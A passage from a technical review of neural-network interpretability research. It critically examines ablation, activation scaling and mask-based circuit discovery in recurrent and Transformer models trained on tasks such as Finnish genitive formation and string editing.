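| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Judging by their update gates, the units in the 1,024-unit network seem to form something close to functional groups. Different units stop updating at different positions, so each set of units keeps the token that was current when it stopped.

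The smallest networks use the same units for all positions. Their update gates close gradually and together, so each new token enters the state on a smaller scale than the one before. With made-up scales, the state after reading a, b and c might be $1 \cdot a + 0.1 \cdot b + 0.01 \cdot c$, where each letter stands for a vector. The output layer produces a because it dominates the sum. The network then receives a as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves $0.1 \cdot b + 0.01 \cdot c$, where b dominates. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to remove each layer to reach the next.

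To replace the token at position $j$, they subtracted a learned vector for the old token and added one for the new token, both multiplied by a learned scale for that position. In the networks with 64 units, this produced the predicted sequence 87% of the time. Without the exponential change in scale across positions, accuracy fell to 21%.

A search for the neurons that store the tokens would fail in these small networks, although the networks store almost every token correctly. Csordás and colleagues trained linear classifiers and more powerful non-linear ones to read all the tokens from the final state at once, and neither kind could decode the sequence. Classifiers that removed the tokens one by one, as the network does, succeeded. The three-stage procedure of Lee and colleagues starts with a linear classifier and rejects a hypothesis if accuracy is too low, so it could reject a correct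 hypothesis about what the network stores. Zeroing a group of units could not remove just one position either, because every unit may contribute to every position.

The magnitude-based replacement also works in 94% of cases for the largest networks, even though these have a separate part of the state for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest this is because all the networks close their gates in order as the sequence goes on. The replacement uses a different decay rate for each unit, so it can approximate the sharper gate closing in the large networks well enough to change the right token.

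## Finnish consonant gradation: one rule or many memorised changes

Csordás and colleagues found that some networks share units between positions, while others use separate units. In *Do RNN States Encode Abstract Phonological Processes?*, Silfverberg, Tyers and colleagues (2021) studied a similar question in Finnish grammar. They trained LSTM encoder-decoders to turn nouns into their genitive forms, which involves 17 different sound changes, and examined whether the same encoder units respond to all of them.

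### Seventeen changes with a common trigger

Many Finnish nouns alternate between a strong and a weak form of the last p, t or k in their stem. Linguists call this consonant gradation. It usually happens when an ending such as the genitive -n closes the final syllable:

| Nominative | Genitive | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| pappi (priest) | papin | pp → p | Quantitative, direct |
| silta (bridge) | sillan | lt → ll | Qualitative, direct |
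| aika (time) | ajan | k → j | Qualitative, direct |
| laite (device) | laitteen | t → tt | Quantitative, inverse |

Quantitative gradation changes the length of the consonant, while qualitative gradation replaces it, merges it with its neighbour or drops it. The genitive has the weak form in direct gradation and the strong form in inverse gradation.

A network could learn these changes as a list, with separate units for pp → p, lt → ll, k → j and so on. Or it could use one group of units to determine whether a word gradates, and other units to work out the new consonant. The first group should then respond similarly to "pappi", "silta" and "aika", although the letters that change have little in common. The network would still have to learn 17 outcomes, because they can share only the signal that something changes.

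Finnish is an imperfect test. The genitive of "auto" (car) is "auton", not "audon", so a network has to learn for some words whether they gradate at all. "Varis" (crow) becomes "variksen", which adds a k but is not gradation. A closed syllable also doesn't always trigger the weak form, since "laitteen" ends in one and still has the strong tt. Some linguistic descriptions of gradation rely on word structure. *Unified description of Finnish consonant gradation* derives it from sound rules alone, and the only information about word structure it uses is the position and type of the boundaries between parts of a word.

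### Ten networks with nearly equal accuracy

Silfverberg and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. Each had a two-layer LSTM encoder and a decoder with Bahdanau attention. The encoder reads the word letter by letter in both directions, and its state at each letter has 250 units from each direction, so the state at the k of "aika" can reflect the final a as well as the letters before the k.

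The data were 4,797 pairs of nominative and genitive forms, made from the most frequent nouns in a collection of Finnish texts. The researchers used 90 percent for training. The rest contained only 84 gradating words, 54 of them with t, so the researchers added words with p and k to reach 162 gradating words, 54 for each consonant.

The ten models' overall accuracy on held-out words ranged from 94.1% to 96.1%. All ten did better on gradating words (94.4 to 97.5%) than on other words (93.0 to 95.8%), so none of the differences described below come from a network that failed to learn gradation.

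### Choosing units by mean activation

To find candidate units, Silfverberg and colleagues compared averages instead of training a classifier. For unit $d$ and a set $X$ of encoder states, the mean activation is

$$a_X(d) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{h \in X} h[d]$$

The candidates are the five units $d$ with the largest $|a_N(d) - a_G(d)|$. Here $G$ contains the states at consonants that gradate, and $N$ contains the states at the last consonant of words without gradation, such as "kana" (chicken) and "auto".

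This score is the simplest form of Probeless, which Antverg and Belinkov proposed later the same year, for an attribute with two values. Unlike a classifier weight, a unit's score doesn't depend on the other units.

The method ignores how much a unit's activation varies within each set, so a unit with a small but perfectly reliable difference between the sets can rank below one whose activations overlap heavily. It can also miss a unit that responds in opposite ways to direct and inverse gradation. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.8 for every direct word, −0.8 for every inverse word and 0 for all others. If there are equally many direct and inverse words, the average activation is zero in both sets and the unit gets the lowest possible score.

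Unit 487 in the third model generally has a positive activation for direct gradation, a negative one for inverse gradation, and one near zero for most words without gradation. It presumably made the list because one direction is more common in the data, so the positive and negative activations didn't cancel in the average. A linear yes-or-no classifier would also have trouble with such a unit, because both positive and negative values indicate gradation. A classifier with separate labels for direct and inverse gradation would find it easily.

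The score also depends on the comparison words. The last consonant of "kana" is an n, so a unit that merely distinguishes p, t and k from other consonants would score high. Comparing gradating words only with words like "auto", which have a p, t or k that stays the same, would rule this out. Unit 487 is strongly active in the loanword "basilika" (basil), which does not gradate and which the model correctly inflected as "basilikan", so the unit may respond to consonants that could gradate, whether or not they do. This example prompted Silfverberg and colleagues to intervene on the units.

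A network that only copies words would be another useful comparison. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) trained small encoder-decoder Transformers on inflection in seven languages, and a second set to copy the dictionary form unchanged. They then trained classifiers to predict features such as voicing from the vectors for single sounds. They scored each classifier by dividing the number of bits needed to encode the labels without it by the number needed with it. This ratio stayed below 1 when they shuffled the labels. The copying models scored as high as the inflection models or higher. Astrach and Pinter suspect noise in the data, but a network may also encode such features because it has to tell sounds apart. A copying network for Finnish would show which of the supposed gradation units appear without any gradation to learn.

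### Testing the candidates on new words

Some of the five largest of 500 differences will be large by chance, so Silfverberg and colleagues used half of the held-out words to find the units and the other half to test them. They compared each candidate's activations at gradating and non-gradating consonants with a t-test, which accounts for the variation within each set, and required significance at the 99.5% level.

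In eight of the ten models, at least one of the five candidates was significantly associated with gradation of p, of t and of k. These units typically responded to both quantitative and qualitative gradation. Models 4, 5 and 6 had three units that were significant for every type tested, models 1, 2 and 10 had two, models 3 and 7 had one, and models 8 and 9 had none.

This is good evidence that most of the networks have units that respond to gradation across different consonants. It doesn't establish the abstract's claim that the models often encode all 17 changes in a handful of units. The tests covered five overlapping categories (p, t, k, quantitative and qualitative), not each of the 17 changes, and some changes are very rare in the data. Of the 54 gradating words with k, the paper counts 50 as quantitative and four as qualitative. About two of those four would be in the test half of the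 data, so a unit could pass the test for k by responding only to kk → k and k → kk.

A model with a common unit can also have specialised ones. In model 3, unit 484 is positive when p or k gradates and negative when t does. Units 484 and 487 together give the decoder information about the direction of the change and some information about the consonant.

### Scaling the activations

The intervention multiplies the chosen units' activations by a factor between 1 and −25. A factor of 1 leaves the network unchanged, 0 is ordinary zero ablation, and −1 reverses the sign of each activation. At −25, an activation of 0.4 becomes −10. The intervention changes the encoder's state only at the consonant that gradates, after the encoder has finished and before the decoder starts.

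Silfverberg and colleagues predicted that negative factors would prevent gradation. They sorted the outputs for all the gradating words into three groups. For "luukku" (hatch), these are:

- the correct form, "luukun";
- the ungradated form, "luukkun", which is right in every other respect;
- nonsense forms, such as "luukuukuukkun".

The ablation studies of translation had no measure like the separate count of ungradated forms. An output such as "luukkun" shows that the network has kept the stem and the genitive ending and lost only the gradation. In most models, the share of ungradated forms first rose as the factor became more negative, then gradually fell. Nonsense forms also became more common.

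The control scaled five randomly chosen units. This produced very few ungradated forms, though it made correct forms rarer and nonsense more common, so damage alone does not explain the difference between the two interventions. The control would be stronger if the random units had been matched for activation, because multiplication changes larger activations more. At a factor of −25, an activation of 0.4 changes by 10.4, but one of 0.02 changes by only about 0.5. The candidates were probably more active than average at these consonants, so the same factor would have changed them more.

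The network may also produce "luukkun" because, without the information about gradation, it falls back on copying the stem and adding -n, which is correct for many Finnish nouns. The result shows that the decoder needs the scaled units to gradate, but not that their activation is enough to cause gradation. The study scaled the units only for words that gradate, so it did not test this. The reverse experiment would set the units to their usual values for gradating words while the network inflects a word that normally has no gradation. If this turned "auton" into "audon", the units would be causing gradation.

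For the same reason, the scaling results don't support the abstract's other claim, that scaling controls the direction of gradation. If the sign of a unit determines the direction, reversing the sign in a direct word should produce a strengthened consonant. The researchers would have classed such a form as nonsense, along with every other error, so the only evidence about direction comes from the activations.

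### Three models that don't fit together

The effect of scaling varied greatly between models. Three of them show how poorly the tests of activation predicted the result. The middle columns give the average difference in activation for each consonant over a model's five candidates, calculated from the paper's figures for single units:

| Model | Accuracy on gradating words | Units significant for every type | k | p | t | Most ungradated forms |
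|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95.7% | 1 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.12 | About 7% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.10 | Almost none |
| 9 | 96.9% | 0 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.11 | Over half |

Scaling affected model 9 more than any other model, even though none of its units passed every test. It hardly affected model 7, which had a unit that did. The differences for p and t are almost the same in models 8 and 9, although scaling had nearly opposite results in them. Only the differences for k put the models in the expected order, and three models are too few for this to be strong evidence.

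Part of the explanation may be that scaling can change up to five units at once. The candidate units in model 9 differ in strength across consonants. Unit 438 has a difference of 0.49 for k but 0.08 for t, while unit 446 has 0.42 for p and 0.21 for t. Together, the candidates cover all three consonants, so they can control gradation without a single unit that represents it generally. This doesn't fit either a single rule or a list of 17 changes very well.

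The number of significant units could also depend on a few words, because the test half has about 27 gradating words per consonant. Unit 446 in model 9 has differences of 0.18, 0.42 and 0.21 for k, p and t, and unit 142, a candidate in model 7, has 0.21, 0.32 and 0.17. Finding one significant unit in one network and none in another is therefore weak evidence that the two networks work differently.

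The scaling percentages are best cases, because Silfverberg and colleagues chose whichever number of scaled units, from one to five, produced the most ungradated forms. They also measured the effect on all the gradating words, including those they had used to find the units. Both choices favour finding an effect, which makes its near-absence in model 8 more striking.

They suggest that model 8 may represent gradation more redundantly, so that changing a few units leaves enough information elsewhere. But the decoder may not use the candidate units at all. Most of them respond mainly to p. The strongest, unit 441, has a difference of 0.46 for p and less than 0.04 for k and t. Scaling it might well have little effect on words with k or t, but a third of the test words have p, and the model still applied gradation to those too. The decoder must either get the same information from elsewhere or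 not use these units.

Scaling more units could help decide between the two explanations, since five units are only 1% of the encoder's state. If model 8 stores the information redundantly, ungradated forms should appear as more of the units that carry it are scaled. If the candidate units are irrelevant, scaling a small group chosen by a different ranking should produce these forms, perhaps with separate groups for p, t and k. The type of intervention may matter too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that the results of zeroing and resampling the same neurons in language models disagreed completely.

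### Activations the encoder can't produce

Multiplying by −25 pushes any activation larger than 0.04 in either direction outside an LSTM unit's range. The tense experiments of Bau and colleagues had the same problem. The scaled state also affects the attention weights, so an extreme value can change both which letters the decoder attends to and the information it gets from them.

Extreme values aren't necessarily misleading. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside a network's natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless, but in other cases it activates pathways that are dormant on ordinary inputs, and the intervention produces the expected output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

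*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu, 2026) planted such pathways in pretrained language models to test whether they could be detected. Its interventions were activation patching, which copies activations from another input, and distributed alignment search. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, one method depended on such units in about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement. Multiplying by −25 is much cruder than either method, so even the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia offer little reassurance here.

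For Finnish, the ungradated forms that appear at factors between 1 and −1 are better evidence than those at the extremes, because these factors keep the units within their normal range. It would be better still to replace the candidate units' activations at the tt of "katto" (roof) with their activations at the t of "auto". If these units carry the signal for gradation, the output should change from the correct genitive, "katon", to "katton".

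### The same accuracy from different seeds

Silfverberg and colleagues might have reported that a few units control gradation if they had trained only model 9, but they would have found almost nothing with only model 8. Training ten models was unusually careful for this kind of study. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training, points out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it also appears when the model is trained with another random seed.

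Similar networks for English vary in their output too. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained 20 LSTM encoder-decoders to form the past tense, ten on each of two sets of verbs. All were almost perfect on their training verbs. But on invented verbs such as "scride", the correlation between a model's probabilities for regular forms and those of human speakers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. The models usually agreed on the most likely form and differed on the second most likely. Training on one correct answer per verb doesn't determine these preferences, just as training on genitives doesn't determine which units signal gradation.

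Different random seeds can lead to different groups of units, even on a very simple task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 gated recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s in a binary sequence is odd or even, and all reached 100% accuracy. For every possible set of hidden units, they replaced the activations with those from another sequence and measured how often the output changed accordingly. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In ten networks, the size of this set changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

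He and colleagues tested every set exhaustively, so these differences can't come from a ranking that missed the right units. The differences depend on the 90% threshold, however, since a small change in a set's success rate can move it across the threshold and change the reported size. The Finnish study leaves more room for doubt, because a bad ranking and a genuinely different network would both produce results like model 8's.

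Different neurons may also control gradation in different words. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that groups of neurons in language models were specific to a task, but that only a small fraction of the neurons recurred across individual examples of it. Silfverberg and colleagues report only how many words lost their gradation. If scaling model 9's candidate neurons affected mostly words with k, for instance, those neurons would control only part of gradation. Separate results for p, t and k would show whether this is the case.

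### An error that suggests generalisation

One of the networks' mistakes is evidence about what they learned. Model 3 wrote the genitive of "bambu" (bamboo) as "bammun" instead of "bambun". Silfverberg and colleagues note that this type of gradation didn't occur in the training data. The nearest change in their list is mp → mm, as in "rumpu" (drum), which becomes "rummun". The network seems to have extended this change from p to its voiced counterpart, b.

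Finnish speakers make similar extensions in some loanwords, such as "dubata" (to dub), whose first-person form is "dubbaan". A network that stored only a fixed list of letter changes would have no entry for mb → mm, but one that inflected new words by analogy with similar stored words could also produce "bammun" from "rummun". Silfverberg and colleagues describe memorisation as this kind of nearest-neighbour behaviour. They examined the vectors for p and b, whose similarity might have explained the change, but found no clear reason for it.

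The same model also gave the genitive of "salko" (pole) as "salkon" instead of "salon". It missed one of the 17 established changes but produced a new one. Any generalisation it had learned did not apply reliably to known cases.

Scaling the activations of the candidate units in model 3 could test whether they cause the error "bammun". If they do, reducing their activation at the b should restore "bambun", and an intervention meant to disrupt gradation would correct the output. If "bammun" persists, the network must be producing it in some other way.

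Later studies have tested generalisation deliberately rather than relying on chance errors. Muradoğlu and Hulden (2023), in *Do transformer models do phonology like a linguist?*, examined whether exposure to one sound rule helps a model to infer another, and concluded that it can generalise categories such as vowels and syllables. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) used invented Spanish verbs with consonant alternations that don't exist in Spanish, which makes failures harder to interpret. As the paper acknowledges, a model that fails may not have generalised the verb pattern, or it may just be unable to handle the unfamiliar alternation. The success with "bambu" is also ambiguous, because a single correct result with an unfamiliar consonant doesn't show whether the network generalised the rule or confused b with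 p.

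## String editing in an encoder-decoder Transformer

The Finnish study, like the studies of translation, first ranked the units and then intervened on the best ones. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) combined the two steps. The researchers trained a mask that specifies which neurons to keep and which to ablate, and chose the neurons by how much the output changed without them. Their network is an encoder-decoder Transformer that performs ten operations on strings, such as reversing them. They searched for one group of neurons per operation and called each group a circuit.

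### Neurons in a Transformer

A Transformer holds a vector for every position in the sequence, rather than one hidden state updated from symbol to symbol, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of modules that read the vectors and add their output to them. Self-attention modules combine information from different positions of the same sequence, while feed-forward modules process each position separately. The decoder also has cross-attention modules, which read the encoder's final vectors much as the decoder of Bahdanau and colleagues reads the encoder's states.

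Mondorf and colleagues define a neuron as one coordinate of a module's output. Their network has six encoder layers with two modules each and six decoder layers with three modules each. Each module outputs 512 coordinates, so the network has 30 × 512 = 15,360 neurons. Many other studies use "neuron" to mean a unit inside a feed-forward module, so percentages of neurons in different Transformers may not be comparable.

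Treating each coordinate of a module's output as a neuron makes it less likely that a single neuron has a single function. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the module's internal values, and no non-linear step treats the coordinates separately, so a function could just as easily correspond to a direction across many coordinates, as the count does in the LSTM of Grant and colleagues.

### Training the mask

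Let $z_i$ be the normal activation of neuron $i$ and $\tilde{z}_i$ the constant that replaces it in an ablation. The mask has an entry $m_i$ for every neuron, which is 1 to keep it and 0 to ablate it, at all positions in the sequence. There are $2^{15360}$ possible masks, far too many to try. Mondorf and colleagues therefore gave each neuron an adjustable number $s_i$ and used $\sigma(\beta s_i)$, which lies between 0 and 1, in place of $m_i$:

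$$z_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\beta s_i)\,z_i + (1 - \sigma(\beta s_i))\,\tilde{z}_i$$

They froze the network's weights and used gradient descent to find the numbers $s$ that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(y^{\text{full}}, y^{\text{masked}}) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\beta s_i)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the output probabilities of the full network and those of the masked one, which is lowest when the two match. The second term is roughly the number of neurons kept, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each.

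The factor $\beta$ grows during training, which pushes each neuron's mask value towards 0 or 1. A neuron with $s_i = 0.05$ keeps 51% of its activation when $\beta = 1$ and 99.995% when $\beta = 200$. After training, the mask keeps every neuron whose $s_i$ is above zero and ablates the rest.

Unlike a classifier, a mask can distinguish unit 1 from unit 2 in the first section's three-unit network. If the decoder again writes 1 with probability $\sigma(4x_1)$, zeroing unit 1 raises the first term by 0.60, so training should keep it as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.60. Zeroing unit 2 or 3 leaves the first term unchanged, so training removes both for any positive $\lambda$.

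The training also evaluates all the neurons together, so it can keep neurons that matter only in combination. But a mask does not show what a neuron contains. One neuron in the group for copying might store a symbol, while another might keep later modules working within their usual range.

### Ten operations

The strings come from PCFG SET, a dataset that Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues published in 2020 to test whether networks can combine familiar operations. Six operations take one string and four take two. The last column gives the full network's accuracy on each operation:

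| Operation | Input | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | A B C D | 100% |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D | 99.9% |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D | 94.3% |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A | 98.9% |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A | 99.6% |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A | 99.2% |
| append | A B, C D | A B C D | 84.8% |
| prepend | A B, C D | C D A B | 83.2% |
| remove_first | A B, C D | C D | 97.5% |
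| remove_second | A B, C D | A B | 99.9% |

The input names the operations, and one operation can apply to the result of another. For instance, "reverse append A B, C D" gives D C B A. Mondorf and colleagues trained their 58-million-parameter network on about 83,000 examples covering all ten operations and their combinations. For each mask, they generated 20,000 examples that use only that mask's operation, once or several times, and set aside 4,000 for testing.

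### Faithfulness and size

They evaluated a group by ablating all the other neurons and comparing the output probabilities with those of the full network. Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures agreement with the full network rather than with the correct answer, so a faithful group also reproduces the network's mistakes.

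With mean ablation, the groups for one-string operations all scored above 0.94 on their own operation, and those for two-string operations scored from 0.90 to 0.99. Each group is therefore close to sufficient for its operation. Mondorf and colleagues do not report the opposite test, which would ablate only the group, so the results do not show that the groups are necessary.

The largest group, for prepend, contains 39% of the neurons, or about 6,000. The smallest is for copy, with 13%. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that more complex operations use more of the network. However, the size of a group also depends on $\lambda$, as their own tests on two operations show:

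| $\lambda$ | Copy: faithfulness | Copy: neurons kept | Repeat: faithfulness | Repeat: neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.228 | 2.2% | 0.106 | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.833 | 10.5% | 0.734 | 13.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.943 | 13.3% | 0.951 | 19.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.992 | 16.2% | 0.982 | 32.4% |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 29.8% | 0.994 | 64.8% |

The main results use a $\lambda$ of 0.0001 for the one-string operations and 0.00001 for the two-string ones, so the penalty for keeping a neuron was ten times smaller for the two-string operations. With the smaller $\lambda$, the group for repeat would contain 32% of the neurons instead of 20%, not far below the 39% for prepend. Comparisons at the same $\lambda$ are safer. Prepend still needs more neurons than remove_second, and repeat needs more than copy at every setting except the largest $\lambda$, where neither group works.

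The groups for one-string operations include few of the decoder's self-attention and feed-forward neurons, typically 0 to 10% per module, and a larger share of its cross-attention neurons. This makes sense for copying, which mostly moves symbols from the encoder to the output. The decoder also doesn't need counting neurons like those in Lee and colleagues' GRU, because a Transformer receives each position as part of its input.

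### Testing a group on another operation

If the network reuses parts, the group for one operation might also perform a related one. When Mondorf and colleagues ran the copy group on swap inputs, its faithfulness was 0.64 over all output tokens but 0.01 on the tokens where the correct outputs for copying and swapping differ.

The first figure looks like partial success at swapping, but a group that can only copy would achieve about the same. These are the correct outputs for a string of five symbols:

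| Operation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | A | B | C | D | E | end |
| swap | E | B | C | D | A | end |

Four of the six tokens are the same in the answers to both operations. A network that copies perfectly when instructed to swap would match the full network on those four and score about 4/6 = 0.67. On the first and fifth tokens, which differ, the copy group's predictions almost never matched the full network's. Shared tokens inflate the score in any comparison of operations whose answers largely coincide, and longer strings make this worse.

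Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the copy group largely keeps copying even when the input specifies a swap. That is plausible, but the group would also score 0.01 if it produced nonsense at both ends of the string. Counting how often its output began with A and ended with E would distinguish the two.

The ablation itself may make the group more likely to copy. Mean ablation sets the removed neurons to their average activations over the copying examples, all of which contain the instruction to copy. A neuron that signals this instruction hardly varies between the examples, so replacing its activation with the average changes little, and the mask need not keep it. When the input instead contains an instruction to swap, the neuron stays at a value typical of copying. The signal is probably weaker than normal, since the average covers all positions in the sequence. The copy group may therefore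 contain neurons that carry out the copying, while the constant activations outside it help to select the operation.

Some groups transfer well to another task. The repeat group copies 90% of strings correctly and the echo group copies 83%, but the copy group can't repeat or echo strings. This is consistent with the network using its copying neurons as one part of repeating and echoing.

### Overlap between groups

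The overlap between groups gives some support to this idea, because most of the copy group's neurons also belong to the other groups. Mondorf and colleagues measured overlap as the number of neurons two groups share divided by the number in either group. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30. The reverse, swap and shift groups overlapped more, scoring 0.36 to 0.42, and in each pair about 60% of the smaller group's neurons also belonged to the larger group.

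Random groups also overlap, and larger ones overlap more. Two random groups each containing 20% of the neurons would score 0.11 on average, and two with 39% would score 0.24. A score of 0.25 is therefore well above chance for small groups but not for the largest. Groups that are all concentrated in cross-attention would also share more neurons than this calculation assumes. A fair comparison would use random groups with the same number of neurons in each module as the real groups, much as Nakai and colleagues drew their random units from the same parts of the network.

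Overlap between two groups is also a poor guide to how well they perform each other's tasks. Among the one-string operations, reverse, swap and shift share the most neurons, but their groups do worse on each other's tasks than groups that overlap less. The shared neurons may have different functions in each operation, or the essential neurons may be among those the groups don't share.

### Combining two groups

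Mondorf and colleagues also combined groups by keeping every neuron in at least one of them. The model gets 6% of echo tasks right with only the repeat group, none with only the reverse group, and 78% with the two combined.

They tentatively suggest that the second group's neurons move the first group's activations into a region that suits another operation the full network can perform. In this case, the reverse neurons would change the repeat group's activations so that the network performs an echo. An echo is the whole string followed by its last symbol, and a reversed string begins with that symbol, so the two operations together contain the parts of an echo.

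A simpler possibility is that the reverse group happens to include neurons that echo needs. The full network performs echo almost perfectly, so adding neurons to an incomplete group brings it closer to a network that already works. One could test this by adding the same number of random neurons from the same modules to the repeat group. If that also raised accuracy on echo to nearly 78%, the result would have little to do with combining repeat and reverse.

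Adding neurons to a group can also destroy an ability. The repeat group alone handles 86% of repeat tasks, but its union with the swap group handles none. This may be due to the constants that replace the activations of the ablated neurons. In a union, these constants are averages from the first group's examples, in this case swap. Averages from the repeat examples might give a different result, and Mondorf and colleagues note that the order of the two groups matters for this reason.

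The same union reaches 56% on reverse, compared with 27% for swap alone and 12% for repeat alone. Mondorf and colleagues take such gains as evidence of some modularity. That evidence would be stronger if their theory predicted which combinations should work, but it does not predict that combining repeat and reverse gives good results on echo while combining swap and repeat gives mediocre results on reverse.

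### A check on networks with known neurons

Nobody knows the correct group of neurons in a trained network, so there is nothing to check a mask against. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also used Tracr, a compiler that translates programs written in the language RASP into the weights of a Transformer. They wrote programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap on strings of four symbols. Since the weights follow from the program, they could tell which neurons in the compiled network carry out each operation.

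For copy, reverse and swap, the masks recovered all the individual neurons, and the masked networks behaved exactly like the full ones. The main text makes this claim for all four programs, but the appendix describes the recovery of neurons only for these three. The compiled echo program was right only 42% of the time, and its masked version reproduced this behaviour, including its errors.

This is stronger evidence for the method than any score on the trained network, because it checks the selected neurons against an independent answer. But the compiled networks are much easier to search. They have one to six layers, vectors of 15 to 74 coordinates and no separate encoder, while the trained network has twelve layers and 512 coordinates. Training may also spread one step of a program over hundreds of neurons, and there is no reason to expect a compiler to do the same.

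### What the masks leave out

A group is complete if it contains all the neurons that the network uses for the operation. Mondorf and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee completeness. The objective rewards small groups that preserve the output, so if two neurons can do the same job, training may drop one of them. It can also drop neurons that take over only when others fail.

Repeating the search does not reveal such omissions. Five masks for prepend, trained with different random seeds, selected the same neurons, but the seeds changed only details such as the order of the examples. The network and the mask's starting values stayed the same, so if the method selects only one of two duplicate neurons, it can select the same one every time. The result also comes from a single trained network, whereas Silfverberg and colleagues found large differences between networks trained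 from different seeds.

The choice of constant matters more. Masks trained with zero ablation kept about as many neurons as those trained with mean ablation, but often different ones, especially for one-string operations. The neurons differed even for zero-ablation groups with high faithfulness. The zero-ablation masks were less faithful overall, and for one-string operations they did not show the same pattern of transfer between tasks.

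Part of the difference probably comes from neurons with nearly constant activation, which can look dispensable under mean ablation but necessary under zero ablation. Mondorf and colleagues write that a group's behaviour depends on what it excludes as well as what it includes.

### Masks over weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had already trained masks to find functional parts of networks, but their masks removed individual weights instead of neurons. They compare units to wires, which can carry information for several functions while different weights perform the computations. On this view, two operations can share many neurons without sharing a computation, so the overlaps in the string-editing network may overstate how much computation it reuses.

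The method gives each weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. During training, it uses these probabilities to draw random masks that multiply each weight by 1 or 0, and it adjusts the probabilities to preserve performance on a chosen task with as few weights as possible. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

A simple experiment tested whether networks reuse a function. A network received four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and had to produce $a + b$ and $c + d$, both modulo 100. The two sums had separate input and output units, but a network could learn addition once and use it for both. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the first sum, then inverted it to keep only the weights that the mask had removed. The LSTM's accuracies were:

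| Weights kept | $a + b$ | $c + d$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those selected for $a + b$ | 100% | 1% |
| All others | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. The network had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights. Inverting the mask also tests whether the weights are necessary, a test missing from the string-editing study. The first sum fails without its weights, while the second still works.

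Csordás and colleagues also checked that their method could detect sharing. In a feed-forward network, they copied the input and output weights of one pair of numbers to the other, so the hidden layers could not distinguish the pairs. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers.

The two sums are less cleanly separated in the hidden layers. When the researchers inverted the mask only in those layers and left the input and output layers unmasked, accuracy was around 90% for both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. They suggested that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the addition, but could not explain why this appeared only when the input and output layers were unmasked. The weights selected for the first sum were therefore sufficient to compute it, but those in the hidden layers were not strictly necessary.

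In another experiment, a network used the same input and output units for both addition and multiplication. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the operations are. All ten string operations use the same input and output symbols, so their groups should overlap somewhat even if the network never reuses copying as a function.

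### Weight masks in sequence-to-sequence models

Csordás and colleagues applied the same method to two sequence-to-sequence models, an LSTM and a Transformer, on SCAN, a dataset of commands that a model has to translate into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In one standard split, the training set contains "jump" only by itself, while the test set combines it with other words. Models trained on this split usually fail the test.

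The models may have failed because they learned general rules but didn't recognise that "jump" works like "walk" or "run", or because they never learned general rules. To distinguish these causes, Csordás and colleagues first trained the models on a random sample of all commands, including combinations with "jump". The models could then solve the whole task. They then trained a mask only on the commands from the restricted training set. If "jump twice" used the same weights as "jump" and "walk twice", the masked model should still handle it.

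Accuracy on the combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights for the output JUMP, which suggests that these weights helped the model produce JUMP in particular combinations. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the model had learned patterns for recognising when to produce JUMP, rather than a rule that works for any action.

This is good evidence that the models needed additional weights for combinations, but those weights may not be specific to combinations. Recognising the one-word command "jump" is easy, so a few output weights may be enough. Longer commands might need the rest of those weights because their hidden states are harder to distinguish. The masked models still generalised better than models trained only on the restricted data, so they must have kept some of what they had learned about combinations before masking.

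A second test used Transformers trained on five kinds of math problems, including sorting numbers and solving linear equations. Masks trained on easy problems consistently performed worse on hard ones, although the same rules apply to both. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets also contain some easy problems.

For SCAN, Csordás and colleagues had to change the LSTM to make the method work. With word vectors of the original size, the LSTM could pass the input on in many redundant ways, so each weight was unlikely to be kept, and the final threshold removed the entire connection from the input to the hidden layer. Reducing the word vectors to 16 coordinates solved the problem, but the results therefore apply to a less redundant model than the original.

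### Ablating across domains in large language models

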